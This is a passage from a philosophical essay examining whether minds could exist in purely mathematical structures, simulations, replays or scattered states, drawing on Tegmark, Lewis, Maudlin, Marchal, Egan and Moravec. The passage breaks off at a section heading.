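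The argument does not apply to Tegmark's view either. The mapmaker divides a continuous physical process into symbols, but a mathematical structure needs no mapmaker because its elements are distinct by definition. In a footnote that cites Tegmark, Lerchner says that even if the universe were informational at bottom, turning its states into a computer's symbols would still require a mapmaker. This concerns computers inside the universe, not the universe itself. He also says that expecting an algorithmic description to produce the quality it describes is like expecting the formula for gravity "to physically exert weight". Tegmark would agree that a formula weighs nothing, but he distinguishes the formula from the structure it describes, which on his view already contains planets, scales and people who feel heavy.

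## Whether an abstract being could tell that it is abstract

The best argument that nothing has to breathe fire into the equations is based on the idea that if a mathematical structure contains people who feel heavy, it also contains people who insist that they are real. We can imagine a structure just like our world's, except that one grain of sand is missing from a planet nobody will ever visit. Without that difference, it would be our own world's structure, which something does have. Even if nothing has this other structure, it still contains someone who corresponds to you.

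1. Your counterpart's brain states match yours, and so do her words, including "I am real".
2. She arrives at those words by the same reasoning as you do.
3. You would therefore say and infer the same things whether or not anything had your structure.
4. So nothing you say or infer is evidence that anything has it.
5. An ingredient that makes no difference to what anyone says or infers is idle, and we have no reason to believe in it.

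### "Actual" as a word like "here"

The argument adapts one about possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. David Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours. In *Anselm and actuality*, Lewis (1970) proposed that "actual" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it and where. A woman in Paris and a man in Lima can both truthfully say "I am here". Similarly, people in every world speak truly when they call their own world actual. Lewis thought the best evidence for this proposal was that it explains why nobody can seriously wonder whether she is actual.

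Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, used the same point against those who agree that there are many worlds but think that only ours has a special status. He wrote that we would be remarkably lucky to live in the special world and could never know that we did, since "unactualized dollars buy no less unactualized bread". Bricker (2006), in *Absolute Actuality and the Plurality of Worlds*, spells out the reasoning. If people in other worlds have experiences exactly matching mine but lack the special status, then none of my evidence rules out that I lack it too, so I do not know that I am actual. Lewis found that conclusion absurd and rejected the special status.

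If we replace "actual" with "instantiated", we get something close to the argument about your counterpart. But Lewis's other people are flesh and blood rather than abstract, and they feel pain just as we do. In Hawking's terms, all of Lewis's worlds have the fire, and "actual" refers only to the speaker's own world. His argument starts from people who already have experiences, so it cannot show that people who exist only as mathematics have them.

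In *The Way of Actuality*, Cowling extends the indexical account to the word "concrete". Two things are concrete relative to each other if every part of one is related in space and time to every part of the other. Otherwise, they are abstract relative to each other. So you are concrete relative to your chair but abstract relative to a donkey in another possible world. On this account, you can know that you are concrete as easily as you can know that you are here.

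This would help a defender of abstract minds if a person in a mathematical structure were concrete relative to her own surroundings. However, Cowling says that numbers and sets have no relations in space or time and are therefore abstract relative to every world. This is open to dispute, because Cowling follows Lewis in allowing that relations merely analogous to those of space and time could connect the parts of a world, and the relations in a mathematical model of spacetime might qualify. But whether "earlier than" in a structure resembles one event happening before another is as doubtful as whether "causes" in a structure is causing. Even if "concrete" does work like "here", it does not follow that the structure contains anyone who could use the word.

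### Adams's objections and Lewis's replies

Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, finds it implausible that actuality is only a relation to ourselves. We do not think that Henry Kissinger differs from the Wizard of Oz only in his relation to us. We also think it matters morally whether something is actual. A sad story can move us, but we do not believe it is bad that its sorrows occur in some non-actual world. Adams asks what is wrong with bringing about an evil if all worlds are on a par and the evil will happen in another world anyway.

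Lewis answers that nothing we do could change the total amount of good and evil across all the worlds, but that this should trouble only someone who aims to improve the total. Most people care about what they do and the people it affects. A torturer still hurts his victim, however many other victims there are in other worlds. This is a good answer to the question about conduct, but it does less to make us think of Kissinger and the Wizard as equally real.

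Adams's other objection concerns prediction. Suppose someone writes, "Actually, people will land on Mars by 2100." Adams thinks this same act of writing occurs in many possible worlds, which share a history up to now and then diverge. If "actually" means "in the world where this act occurs", the prediction is true in some of those worlds and false in others, and the writer has no more reason to make it than to make the opposite one. Lewis avoids the problem by holding that each person and each event belongs to only one world, so the writers in other worlds are merely similar to this one. Adams replies that we ordinarily think the very same person has several possible futures. This counts against Lewis's view but doesn't make it inconsistent.

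### The Secret Fire

Scott Alexander (2025), in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, applies similar reasoning to mathematics. A reader of his blog had objected that mathematical objects might exist only in a game we play in our minds, which Alexander called a strong attack on Tegmark's hypothesis but thought he could sidestep. In J. R. R. Tolkien's creation story, angelic beings sing of a possible universe, and God makes it exist by giving it the Secret Fire. Alexander takes Tegmark to be claiming that there is no Secret Fire. On this reading, we live in a possible world, and we have experiences because the "schematic" of that world includes beings who have them. Alexander suggests that we can say with confidence that humans are conscious without supposing that they have any special kind of existence, just as we can say with confidence that unicorns have one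 horn even though they do not exist.

The comparison with unicorns seems to support the opposite view, that abstract structure is not enough for consciousness. "According to the story, the unicorn has a horn" can be true even if no horn has ever existed. Likewise, "according to the description, she is conscious" can be true even if nobody is conscious. If we could drop the words "according to the description", describing someone with a terrible headache would be enough to cause a real one.

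A purely mathematical schematic would not include a line about consciousness, and if the structure and dynamics argument is right, nobody could deduce one from the rest of the schematic. We could just as easily add a line stating that the beings are not conscious as one stating that they are.

Alexander's other comparison, with the Mandelbrot set, is better. To find out whether a number *c* belongs to the set, start with *z* = 0 and repeatedly apply the rule

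new *z* = *z*² + *c*

If *c* is −1, the results alternate between −1 and 0 and never grow, so −1 is in the set. If *c* is 1, the results are 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and so on without limit, so 1 is not in the set. Applied to complex numbers, which fill a plane, the rule produces endlessly detailed spirals that nobody designed. Alexander asks us to imagine a four-dimensional relative of the set that somehow encodes a working brain. Would there be something it is like to be that brain?

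If numbers exist at all, −1 is in the set, and not merely according to somebody's description. The brain's pattern would be there in the same way, so we cannot answer this by pointing out that stories do not make things so. But the spirals are shapes, so it is no surprise that a structure contains them, and this leaves open whether a structure can also contain an experience. The word "encodes" is also a problem, because Putnam could find any automaton in a rock by choosing a suitable code, and an infinite set of numbers offers far more codes to choose from.

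### When the computer stays off

*The mathematical universe: the map that is the territory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches Alexander's conclusion by supposing that our universe is a simulation running on an old personal computer with an enormous hard drive. If someone switched the computer off for a billion years and then restarted it, we would not notice. Nor would we feel any more real if a hundred computers ran the same simulation. The essay suggests that if running the simulation on a hundred computers makes us no more real than running it on one, then running it at all may not make us more real either.

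The essay concludes, "Existence is what mathematical possibility feels like from the inside." It argues that a computer has no special instruction for making things exist or feel, and only works out facts that hold anyway, just as 2 + 2 is 4 whether or not anyone adds it up. Those facts include what the simulated people think and feel, so switching off the machine only prevents outsiders from learning what happens next.

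Going from one computer to none differs from going from a hundred to one, just as a recipe makes equally good cake with one baker or a hundred but no cake without a baker. That people in a simulation would not notice if it stopped for good does not show that they would still be conscious, because the dead do not notice that they have died either. The lack of a special instruction for feeling proves little, because a chess computer has no single instruction for playing chess either. Functionalists think that experience comes from carrying out the whole computation, which a switched-off computer does not do.

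The argument therefore works only if a mind is more like a sum, which has an answer even if nobody works it out, than like a cake, which has to be baked. The essay assumes this when it treats consciousness as a property of the structure rather than of the computer. It acknowledges that some readers take the argument to refute its starting point, that simulated people can be conscious. They think that if this means people in a simulation nobody runs are conscious too, it must be false. The essay replies that the conclusion is unusual but not inconsistent. That is a fair reply, but people may still doubt that simulated people can be conscious more than they doubt that the computer has to be running.

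The essay also raises Adams's moral question. It argues that torturing a million identical simulations is the same as torturing one, or none, provided that nothing in our world influences what happens inside them. It advises readers not to feel sorry for people suffering in other realities, and says concern should begin where a simulation and our universe affect each other. This is sensible advice about where to direct our efforts, but it fits badly with the theory. If those people hurt exactly as we do, being unable to help them is no reason not to feel sorry for them.

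### Proving that somebody is self-aware

Heinrich (2018), in *The Relativity of Existence*, begins with a similar story about a simulation, admits that it is not a sound argument, and then tries to supply a proof. He reasons that our reality contains no contradictions and assumes that it contains a finite amount of information. Someone could therefore write down axioms that imply every truth about it, if necessary with one axiom for each fact. The existence of each self-aware person, and of each of her thoughts, would then be a theorem.

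Next, Heinrich changes an axiom that the proof of that theorem does not use, such as the outcome of a single quantum measurement. The new axioms contradict the old ones, but they still imply the same person with the same thoughts, so she has the same grounds in both systems for believing her world is real. Heinrich concludes that no system is objectively the real one, and that each is real from the inside. On his reading, Descartes's "I think, therefore I exist" proves only that one exists relative to some set of axioms.

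But proving a theorem shows only that it must be true if the axioms are. It follows from "all dragons breathe smoke" and "Boris is a dragon" that Boris breathes smoke, but deducing this produces no smoke. Since Heinrich allows an axiom for every fact, we could also take "somebody has a headache" as an axiom and prove it in one line without giving anyone a headache.

His second argument is that only tautologies are objectively true, because a proof of anything else rests on axioms that themselves need proof. This confuses being true with being provable. A coin under a cup may be heads up even if no one could prove it without assumptions. Descartes also concluded that he existed because he noticed that he was thinking, not because he derived it from axioms about the world. A set of axioms may imply that someone thinks, but that alone does not show that anyone is there to notice.

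### Whether the counterpart believes anything

The argument about your counterpart assumed that she speaks and reasons. Parsons (2013), in *Might I have been non-actual?*, gives a reason to doubt this. He points out that Lewis's worry arises only if non-actual people are "just as much people, as we are". Many philosophers think that merely possible worlds are only representations of how things might have been. On that view, worrying that you might not be actual is like worrying that you might be a character in a novel.

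Parsons imagines a gallery with a picture of every way the world could be. Each picture can show the gallery with that same picture hanging in it, beside a plaque reading "actualised". In most cases the painted plaque is wrong, and it isn't right even from the point of view of the people in the picture, because they have no point of view. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had suggested that fictional characters are as right, from their own points of view, to say they are real as we are to say we are. Parsons replies that there is no Sherlock Holmes to be right or wrong, and that we can say only that if Holmes existed, he would speak truly when he said "I am actual".

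Adams makes the same distinction about pain. He builds possible worlds out of "world-stories", which are consistent sets of propositions that contain either each proposition or its denial. On his account, feeling a pain in a merely possible world means that a proposition about his pain belongs to one of these sets, while feeling a pain in the actual world is just feeling a pain. He thinks someone who understands the difference will not easily mistake one for the other.

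If your counterpart is like Holmes, she does not believe that she is real, though she would believe it if something had her structure. So the argument gives no example of someone who reasons as you do and reaches a false conclusion.

Tegmark can reply that a mathematical structure is neither a picture nor a set of propositions. The elements of a structure really do stand in their relations, just as −1 really is in the Mandelbrot set, and he thinks some patterns of relations are people. Your counterpart has beliefs if having a belief consists only in having a certain place in such a pattern, but not if it requires neurons or chips to do something. We cannot use the argument to choose between these accounts, because the claim that she reasons as you do already assumes the first.

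### Whether a headache shows that one is concrete

Most people would say that their evidence for being real is what they feel, such as a headache, rather than what they say about being real. Adams considers a theory on which actuality is a simple property of everything actual. He notes that its supporters could say we are as directly acquainted with our own actuality as with our thoughts and sensations, though he rejects the theory for other reasons. Siddharth similarly argued that we learn what concrete existence is from our own experience.

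Bricker's version of Lewis's argument is a problem for this reply if there are other worlds of the kind Lewis describes, because the people in them have headaches too. If those people mistake something they feel for their own actuality, perhaps we do too.

Bricker also shows that it is hard to find anything about ourselves that proves we are not abstract. He asks how he knows that he is not a set and considers several answers.

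| Reason for thinking that one is not a set | Bricker's reply |
|---|---|
| I am concrete | How do you know? |
| I have a location | A baseball team may be a set, and it is wherever its players are |
| I have many parts | So does the set of your smallest parts |
| I weigh 65 kilograms | A set might have the mass of its members taken together |
| I am a person who thinks | If sets can share your other qualities, they may share this one |
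| I could lose a part and still exist | A team can lose a player |

Some of these replies are strained. Most mathematicians would be surprised by the claim that a set might weigh 65 kilograms, and a team is arguably not a set, because it can change its players. But Bricker is right that we need to know both which properties we have and that abstract things lack them, and nobody has ever examined a set to check the second.

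Bricker's solution is that "I am actual" is part of the concept of actuality, just as "I am an individual" is part of the concept of an individual, so we know both trivially. But he believes that actuality is a special property, and that merely possible people share our experiences and concepts but lack it. When they think "I am actual", they are deceived. Bricker accepts that he knows something they do not because he has the right perspective, even though their evidence and reasoning are just as good as his. He calls this position "epistemic chauvinism".

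Bricker could have avoided it by saying that merely possible people have no experiences, but he calls that response desperate. Why should a world that differs from ours by one electron in a lifeless galaxy have no conscious people in it? This objection is good against someone who believes, as he does, that merely possible people have all the same qualities as we do. It is weaker against someone who thinks uninstantiated structures have no experiences. On that view, your counterpart lacks experiences because her world's structure is uninstantiated, not because of the small difference between her world and ours. If a universe had that structure, its people would be as conscious as we are.

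If uninstantiated people feel nothing, your headache shows that you are not one of them, even though your counterpart's words match yours. Similarly, the fact that a dead person cannot tell that she is dead does not mean that living people cannot tell that they are alive. If uninstantiated people do have headaches, you cannot tell from yours whether you are concrete. So you cannot use a headache to persuade Tegmark that experience has to be concrete. But the argument about your counterpart gives you no reason to doubt that you are concrete either, unless someone first shows that she has experiences.

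### Your counterpart and the zombie

Your counterpart resembles a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that has no experience but would still say "I am conscious" for the same physical reasons we do. Illusionists argue from these matching claims that a non-structural quality of experience plays no role in what we say, and Tegmark's supporters can argue the same about instantiation.

Anyone who thinks zombies are possible already accepts that someone could say all the right things and feel nothing, so she will not be persuaded that your counterpart is conscious because it says them. Alexander gives her further support. When a reader told him that consciousness does not exist, he replied that he had used the word only as shorthand, and that a planet of unconscious robots could send one another messages about how well their universe suits robots. That may be all he needs to explain why observers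 find themselves in a universe that suits them. But if unconscious robots could send these messages, the same messages in a mathematical structure are no evidence that anyone there is conscious.

The comparison also fails because you would hear a zombie shout if you stepped on its foot, whereas your counterpart's shout disturbs no air. The zombie's shout would have all its physical causes without experience, which is why experience can seem superfluous. But taking instantiation away from a person also takes away her neurons and vocal cords. Instantiation is the neurons' being there at all, not a further cause alongside them that might be superfluous, so any explanation of why you said "I am real" relies on it.

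Tegmark would answer that in the abstract structure, too, the shout follows from the injured foot. This raises again the earlier doubt about whether a pattern of relations can include real causes.

Someone who rejects zombies doesn't have to accept conscious mathematics either. Physicalists usually say that zombies are impossible because anything physically identical to a conscious person must be conscious too. Your abstract counterpart is not physically identical to you, unless Tegmark is right that being physical is only a matter of structure. A physicalist who disagrees with him can therefore deny that your counterpart feels anything.

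## Whether stored, replayed or scattered states would be enough

A physicalist who denies that your abstract counterpart feels anything can point out that you have neurons and she does not. Several writers have tried to break this large difference into small steps. They begin with a person simulated on a working computer, whom many functionalists would count as conscious, and take away physical activity until only mathematics remains. Anyone who thinks the simulated person is conscious but the purely mathematical one is not has to say at which step the experience stops.

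| Case | What has gone since the case before |
|---|---|
| A computer runs the simulation | (starting point) |
| The same states occur in a different order | The match between the order of events in the computer and in the simulated life |
| Someone replays a recording of the states | Each state's part in producing the next |
| The complete history sits in storage, unread | Any change at all |
| Matching states happen to occur, scattered through space and time | Any object that holds them together |
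| The structure exists only as mathematics | Anything physical |

Searle and Lerchner reject the first case, and supporters of integrated information theory reject it for ordinary computers. The remaining cases challenge functionalists.

### The same states in a different order

A computation does not depend much on its timing. Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, points out that the relationships inside a simulated world would be the same if the computer ran slowly, quickly or intermittently, or stored its numbers as Roman numerals. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, imagines a machine that takes one step every thousand years, with its parts widely scattered for 999 of those years. He finds it very odd that such a process could have an experience, but sees no way to turn this into an objection.

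In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham runs a simulated copy of himself out of order. The computer jumps ten seconds ahead in the Copy's life, then computes the states in between in reverse order. The Copy still experiences time running forwards.

Maudlin's slow machine still produces each state from the one before, but Durham's computer has to begin with a state that includes memories of ten seconds it has not yet simulated. *Dust*, a web page about the novel, objects that nobody could calculate such a state without first calculating the states that gave rise to the memories. Egan agrees that skipping those states would almost certainly be impossible for a simulated brain. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, he says that an algorithm called Hashlife can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps in the game of Life, but is unlikely to help with patterns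 that perform complex computations. He suggests that Durham could instead have calculated the intermediate states in an obscure code, then produced the later state in the ordinary code before the earlier ones.

This repair weakens the example. If the choice of code makes no difference to experience, the Copy lives through its ten seconds in the usual order during the coded calculation, and the scrambled states that follow are only a replay. Egan also accepts that Durham's experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's initial state determines what it will say afterwards, however the computer does the calculation.

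### A recording replayed

In the game of Life, a row of three "on" cells becomes a column of three at the next step, and then a row again. Suppose we record each frame and later copy the frames back onto the grid. The cells go through the same states, but the row no longer produces the column. If we switch off one end of the row during the original game, the other two cells go off at the next step and the grid is empty. If we do the same during the replay, the column appears anyway.

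Bruno Marchal applies this to a mind in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (2004). He assumes that a doctor could replace your brain with a digital one, accurate to some level of detail, without your noticing any change. Alice has such a brain, made of logic gates. In the first version of the story, all her gates break during an exam, but by extraordinary luck cosmic rays make each one do what it should have done. Marchal asks whether she was a zombie during the exam.

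Marchal (2008), in *MGA 2*, replaces the luck with a film. Alice is now dreaming, so she needs no input and gives no output. Her brain lies flat between two sheets of glass, and laser light carries the signals between its gates. Someone films the light throughout a dream. Later the gates fail, and a projector plays the film onto the glass so that every gate lights up at the right time. Marchal thinks a materialist must say Alice is dreaming again, because the same physical activity is taking place.

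Marchal (2008), in *MGA 3*, then removes the projection, on the principle that a system can do without any part it never needs for what it is doing. For example, a car that breaks down only above 90 miles an hour is good enough for a driver who never exceeds 80. Nobody has to watch the film, so we can cut a hole in the screen, and then enlarge the hole until no screen is left. We can do the same to the film itself. In a second version, the frames stand beside a railway line with a lamp behind each, and passengers on a passing train see them move. If nobody has to watch, the train and the lamps are unnecessary. Alice's dream would then depend on a strip of film that does nothing. Marchal concludes that experience does not depend on physical activity at a particular time and place.

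The argument about holes is weak. A raft may stay afloat after losing any single log, but not after losing all of them. The railway is a better example, but a functionalist need not accept the steps leading to it. She can reject the argument at the projection, because no gate there affects any other and Alice's organisation is gone. Marchal himself says that the film "lacks causality between its parts" and only describes a computation. His argument works against materialists who think it is enough for the right physical states to occur in the right order, but most functionalists require more.

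Mixed cases are harder to judge. In a reply to Marchal, Kory Heath imagines creatures in the game of Life, where some cells follow the rules and others copy a record of an earlier run. If half the cells in a creature's brain come from the record, is it conscious? Brent Meeker answered that the source of the states should not matter, because even in an ordinary run the cells do not act on one another; the processor works out every change. But in an ordinary run, a change to one cell still affects its neighbours through the processor, whereas a cell that copies the record is unaffected by its neighbours. A functionalist can say that the creature's experience fades as its organisation does. Unlike Chalmers's Joe, who kept his organisation, this creature would say some things because they were in the recording.

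### Maudlin's laziest machine

The functionalist's answer to the film relies on what would have happened if something had been different. Maudlin asks how little a machine could actually do while still meeting that requirement. He considers three claims:

- Running the right program on the right data is sufficient for an experience such as a toothache.
- Nothing has an experience unless it is performing a computation that is not trivial.
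- Two systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same experience, if any, during that period. An object that never interacts with a system therefore cannot change what it feels.

He starts with Klara, a clockwork computer that may need to be as large as the solar system. Her memory is a row of water troughs, each either full (1) or empty (0). As she runs the program for a toothache, she moves from trough to trough, checking the water and sometimes filling or draining one.

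Once we know Klara's route, we can rearrange the troughs so that she would visit them from left to right. If she returns to a trough, we put a second one at the later place and connect the two with a pipe to keep their water level the same. A simple arm that travels along the row with a hose can then do her work. Covers keep the water out of some troughs, and the arm opens the drains of others by hitting rods. The arm makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain, so it is a recording of Klara rather than a computer.

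Maudlin then adds a stopped copy of Klara at every trough, set to the stage she had reached there. Each trough has a float, joined by a chain to the block that holds the copy still. If the water level differs from that of the original run, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy takes over from the arm. One more copy waits at the end to continue the program.

Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. When it runs on the original data, no float moves and every copy of Klara stays still. But Olympia would have followed the program correctly on any other data, so it is running the program. The first claim therefore implies that Olympia has a toothache. The third implies that the toothache depends only on the arm and the troughs, because nothing else is doing anything. But the second implies that the arm is too simple to have a toothache, so the three claims cannot all be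 true.

Maudlin sharpens the conflict with two small changes. Suppose we hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each stopped copy, without touching them. A copy would now jam if anything released it, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and the toothache should disappear. Or suppose the chains slowly rust over many runs. Once they are so weak that they would snap if a float pulled them, the toothache should stop, even though the same things happen during the run.

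A more complicated version of the machine would meet Chalmers's requirement that a system have separate parts, which he used against Putnam's rock. We could give every part of a simulated brain its own recording and an idle mechanism that would take over if neighbouring parts did anything unexpected.

### Whether idle parts can matter

Computationalists could say that two runs differ physically whenever they differ in what would have happened under other conditions. Maudlin replies that if we remove pinball pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, though another shot would now go differently. He also imagines recording a brain twice, with the same neurons firing at the same times. Between the recordings, someone cuts a connection that played no part in the activity. On the computational view, the person might have been conscious during the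 first recording but not the second.

Supporters of integrated information theory accept something close to this, since they predict that disabling a silent neuron changes the experience. The result is especially awkward for functionalists, though it is not a contradiction. Chalmers argued that flipping a switch could not change a patient's experience from red to blue, because the patient would notice nothing. The metal between Olympia's gears is such a switch, since moving it would make her toothache come and go while nothing she did during the run would show the difference.

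Other critics deny that Olympia runs the program in the relevant sense. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, says that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing something and the actual computations. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, reports Colin Klein's objection that Olympia is an oracle machine, which can consult a ready-made source of answers. Its answers come from an earlier computation, and Klein thinks that consciousness need not depend on machines of this kind. This restriction is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original theory. Knowing whether a machine runs a program would no longer settle whether it is conscious, because we would also have to ask how it gets from one state to the next.

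Standish replies that, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that could physically happen does happen in some branch of reality. In some branches a trough has the wrong amount of water and a copy of Klara does start up, so the copies are not idle across reality as a whole. This rescues the third claim only if a toothache here can depend on events in branches that have no effect on us. Standish does not think it saves materialism. He accepts Marchal's separate argument that if reality is large enough to run every program that could be a human mind, the underlying hardware makes no difference to what anyone observes, and he thinks a multiverse is large enough.

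Maudlin suggests that the mind depends on the pattern of actual causal processes. He has no objection to a brain made of silicon or water pipes, provided that its parts affect one another. The blocked copies of Klara affect nothing, so on his view they add nothing to the mind. This seems the right direction for a functionalist, but actual causes are hard to separate from unrealised possibilities. Alice's brain consists of NOR gates, which work as follows.

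| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | on |
| off | on | off |
| on | off | off |
| on | on | off |

A NOR gate comes on *because* no signal arrives. If we count the silent wires among the causes, we seem to rely on what a signal would have done, which is turn the gate off. If we don't count them, we can cut any wire that stays silent throughout the dream and say that nothing relevant has changed. But cutting enough of them would turn many gates into lamps that are always on. Functionalists need an account of causation that includes the silent wires and excludes the stopped copies of Klara. One difference is that a signal on a silent wire could change what the gate does even if the other wire stayed the same, whereas releasing a copy matters only after the arm has failed. It is unclear whether that difference is enough for consciousness.

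### What Maudlin and Marchal give up

Marchal published his argument in French in 1988, a year before Maudlin's paper and independently of it. He thinks Maudlin's idle copies answer the objection that the film leaves out what would have happened. Maudlin gives up the first claim, and with it the idea that running a program is sufficient for a mind, though he allows that it might still be necessary. Marchal instead keeps the idea that a mind is a computation and gives up the third claim. He associates the pain you feel at a certain place and time with a *type* of computation, which exists in arithmetic whether or not anything physical performs it.

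This requires what Marchal calls arithmetical realism, the assumption that truths of arithmetic, including truths about what each program would do, hold independently of people and of any physical universe. But someone could accept that a program would reach a certain state without accepting that somebody is in pain because of it. The argument from the film gives no separate reason to believe that somebody is in pain. It leaves arithmetic as the only place for the mind once Marchal has assumed that minds are computations and rejected the physical places for them.

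Marchal says he is working out the consequences of a hypothesis, not arguing that it is true. Of the two claims, Maudlin's is better supported. Stimulating a brain can cause pain at that moment, which is direct evidence that experience depends on what the brain is doing at the time. The case for computation rests largely on an argument about replacing neurons with chips, but that argument supports any theory on which the parts must affect one another in the right way, so it does not favour programs in particular.

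### A history on a memory stick

Tegmark argues that if our universe is a simulation, each step of the computer need not correspond to a moment of our time, though people often assume it must. The inhabitants could not tell how fast the computer was running, and general relativity provides no single, natural clock for its steps to follow. If the universe is a four-dimensional object that includes all of history, a computer could simply store it. The computer would then specify the history rather than compute it, and Tegmark thinks the inhabitants would feel just as real.

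The format of the data should not matter to them either, so we can compress it. A description of the initial state, the equations and a way of applying them would be enough, and Tegmark thinks these may be very simple. The whole description would then probably fit on one memory stick, with no processor. He finds it absurd that the stick's existence could affect whether the universe it describes exists. Even if it did, he adds, parts of that universe would contain an identical stick, which would support its own existence.

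The first step moves too quickly, because an experience might not depend on how fast a computer runs and yet depend on its running.

Compression also changes what is on the stick. Suppose an enormous stick stores every moment separately, including what a woman does on Monday and Tuesday. If we alter Monday's data so that she breaks her leg, she still goes dancing on Tuesday, because neither day's data affects the other's. On a compressed stick, changing the initial state would change everything that follows from it, but Tuesday isn't stored there and has to be calculated. A functionalist can reject the first stick because its states don't depend on each other, and the second because it has the rules for that dependence but not the resulting states. She can do this even if she agrees with Tegmark that past and future are equally real, because in her own four-dimensional brain, Monday's states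 are among the causes of Tuesday's.

The objection to Durham's experiment applies here too. If nobody can obtain the later states without computing the earlier ones, the enormous stick exists only because a computer once ran the simulation or because someone was extraordinarily lucky. In the first case, the functionalist can say that any experience belonged to that run. Standish similarly argues that the original process supported Alice's dream, and that replaying the film does not create the experience again at a new time and place.

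Tegmark can accept all this, because he was trying to show that the stick is unnecessary, not that it thinks. But the stick is unnecessary only if the structure has conscious inhabitants without it.

### Dust

Data on a memory stick are stored together, but in Egan's dust theory the states that make up a person could occur anywhere, at any time and in any order, connected only by their contents. Egan's character Durham arrives at the theory after his experiments. He reasons that if his experience flowed normally while the computer's states were scrambled, cause and effect inside the computer were irrelevant, and the same states might as well have arisen by chance.

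Many readers objected that a series of states could be conscious only if each caused the next. Egan replies that, according to the dust theory, "there is nothing more to causality than the correlations between states." This resembles Hume's view of causation, but Hume's followers need not accept the dust theory. They say that a switch controls a lamp because the lamp reliably comes on after someone presses the switch. Suppose that a speck of dust near one star matches your brain state now, and another speck, a million years earlier and far away, matches your next one. If we found another speck like the first and looked the same distance away in the same direction, we would have no reason to expect a speck like the second, because we paired the original two only by searching for a match.

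Maudlin considers a similar story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, in which the neurons of a brain are scattered across the universe and each has a cartridge that stimulates it exactly when its old neighbours would have. Maudlin thinks even a computationalist would deny that this is still the same mind. Each neuron would now fire regardless of what the others did, so the neurons would no longer be running the brain's program.

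*Dust* objects that the information comes from how the theory matches the dust to a Copy, not from the dust itself. With a sufficiently inventive redefinition of space and time, we could find every possible Copy in a single 0 and a single 1. The page quotes a joke by Joe Slater in which Egan's final novel is a white card with a spot of ink, since every possible story is already there.

As believers in the dust could answer, a matching exists even if nobody works it out, but it is a mathematical object. If it contains all the information and the dust contains almost none, the dust contributes nothing to the mind.

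Egan does not take the theory very seriously, although he has not heard a convincing refutation of it on purely logical grounds. His own objection concerns how orderly our universe is.

### Moravec's interpretations

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, accepts the conclusion that the dust does nothing. His essay starts from the programs that turn a simulation's numbers into pictures of clouds or a view from a cockpit. The translation can be as complicated as we like, and in principle a huge table could do it by listing a picture for every state. But with the right table, anything, even the passage of time, can be translated into any series of pictures. Putnam had used a similar fact about his rock to attack functionalism. Moravec instead accepts that, given the right translation, the jostling of atoms in a rock is the working of a mind.

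A ticking clock could therefore simulate a world, if we had a book listing what happens in that world at each tick. We could then read the book without the clock. Moravec asks in what sense the simulated world exists if we can do without both the process and the interpretation. He answers that it exists in the way Plato thought numbers do, and that computers, robots, brains and books only let us look at it.

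Moravec anticipates the complaint that one can interact with a running simulation but not with a book. Some old textbooks sent readers to different pages depending on the answer they had given. A large enough book of this sort would contain a response to every possible series of inputs, and Moravec regards a person as a compact version of it. Such a book would supply the alternatives that Alice's film left out. But no response leads to another until a reader turns the pages, so Maudlin would still say that the causal processes are missing.

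If minds depend on interpretation, we also need to know who is interpreting them. In *Existence as Ascription* (Moravec 1999), an experimenter builds a conscious program and a box that lets him talk to it. He dies, the box is destroyed, and the computer keeps running, but no one suspects that it contains a mind. Years later, someone rebuilds the box from his notes, and the program tells a long story about its life in the meantime. Moravec concludes that the program was interpreting itself all along. If we allow this, he says, we must also allow every other interpretation that contains a self-aware observer.

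The example supports a much weaker conclusion, that a mind does not need an audience, which few functionalists would dispute. It does not show that a mind can do without a mechanism, because the program's memories depended on the computer continuing to run, with each state affecting what the program later remembered. If someone had switched the computer off on the day of the accident, the new box would have recovered no memories of the years between. And a pattern in a rock cannot interpret itself as conscious unless there is already someone there to do the interpreting.

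Moravec accepts the moral consequences. He says that the makers of a realistic simulation full of people in pain need be no more wicked than novelists with unhappy characters, because the suffering already exists among the possible worlds and the makers only look on. For him, the moral questions are how the experience affects the viewers and whether any tortured minds escape into our world. Egan, by contrast, regrets that characters in his novel let intelligent life evolve inside a computer, because billions of creatures would have to suffer and die along the way. He says that anyone who really did this would be "utterly morally bankrupt". His regret makes sense only if it matters whether somebody runs the program.

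### What comes back at the last step

Without the dust, only the mathematical object is left. The film, the enormous stick and the dust contain only states, but a mathematical structure can also include rules for states that never occur, as an abstract automaton does.

Marchal can deny that a film is conscious and still believe that arithmetic contains conscious beings, because arithmetic includes all the alternatives that the film leaves out. A functionalist who follows Maudlin will say that no state in arithmetic causes another, just as no gate in Alice's broken brain activates the next.

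## Whether the order we observe counts against worlds that are only mathematics

If arithmetic contains conscious beings, as Marchal believes, then for every person whose world has reliable laws, it seems to contain a vast number of others with the same memories whose surroundings are about to turn into nonsense. We would therefore expect our own surroundings to turn into nonsense, and they have not. Egan regards this as strong evidence against his own dust theory. No other argument about abstract minds relies on observation in this way.

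Egan points out that our universe has much simpler and more uniform laws than it needs to contain observers with a lasting sense of their own existence. He says that if every arrangement of dust containing such observers were real, there would be billions of times more arrangements with chaotic surroundings than with uniform laws. He wrote the ending of *Permutation City* to dramatise his feeling that some deeper principle must be at work, but he has never managed to make the idea precise.

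The same reasoning applies to Tegmark's structures.

1. Every structure that contains an observer is equally real.
2. Of the observers whose experience so far matches ours, the great majority have chaotic surroundings, or soon will.
3. We should therefore expect to see chaos.
4. We see order instead.

Anyone who accepts the second step has to give up either the first step or the inference to the third.

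### Why chaos should be more common

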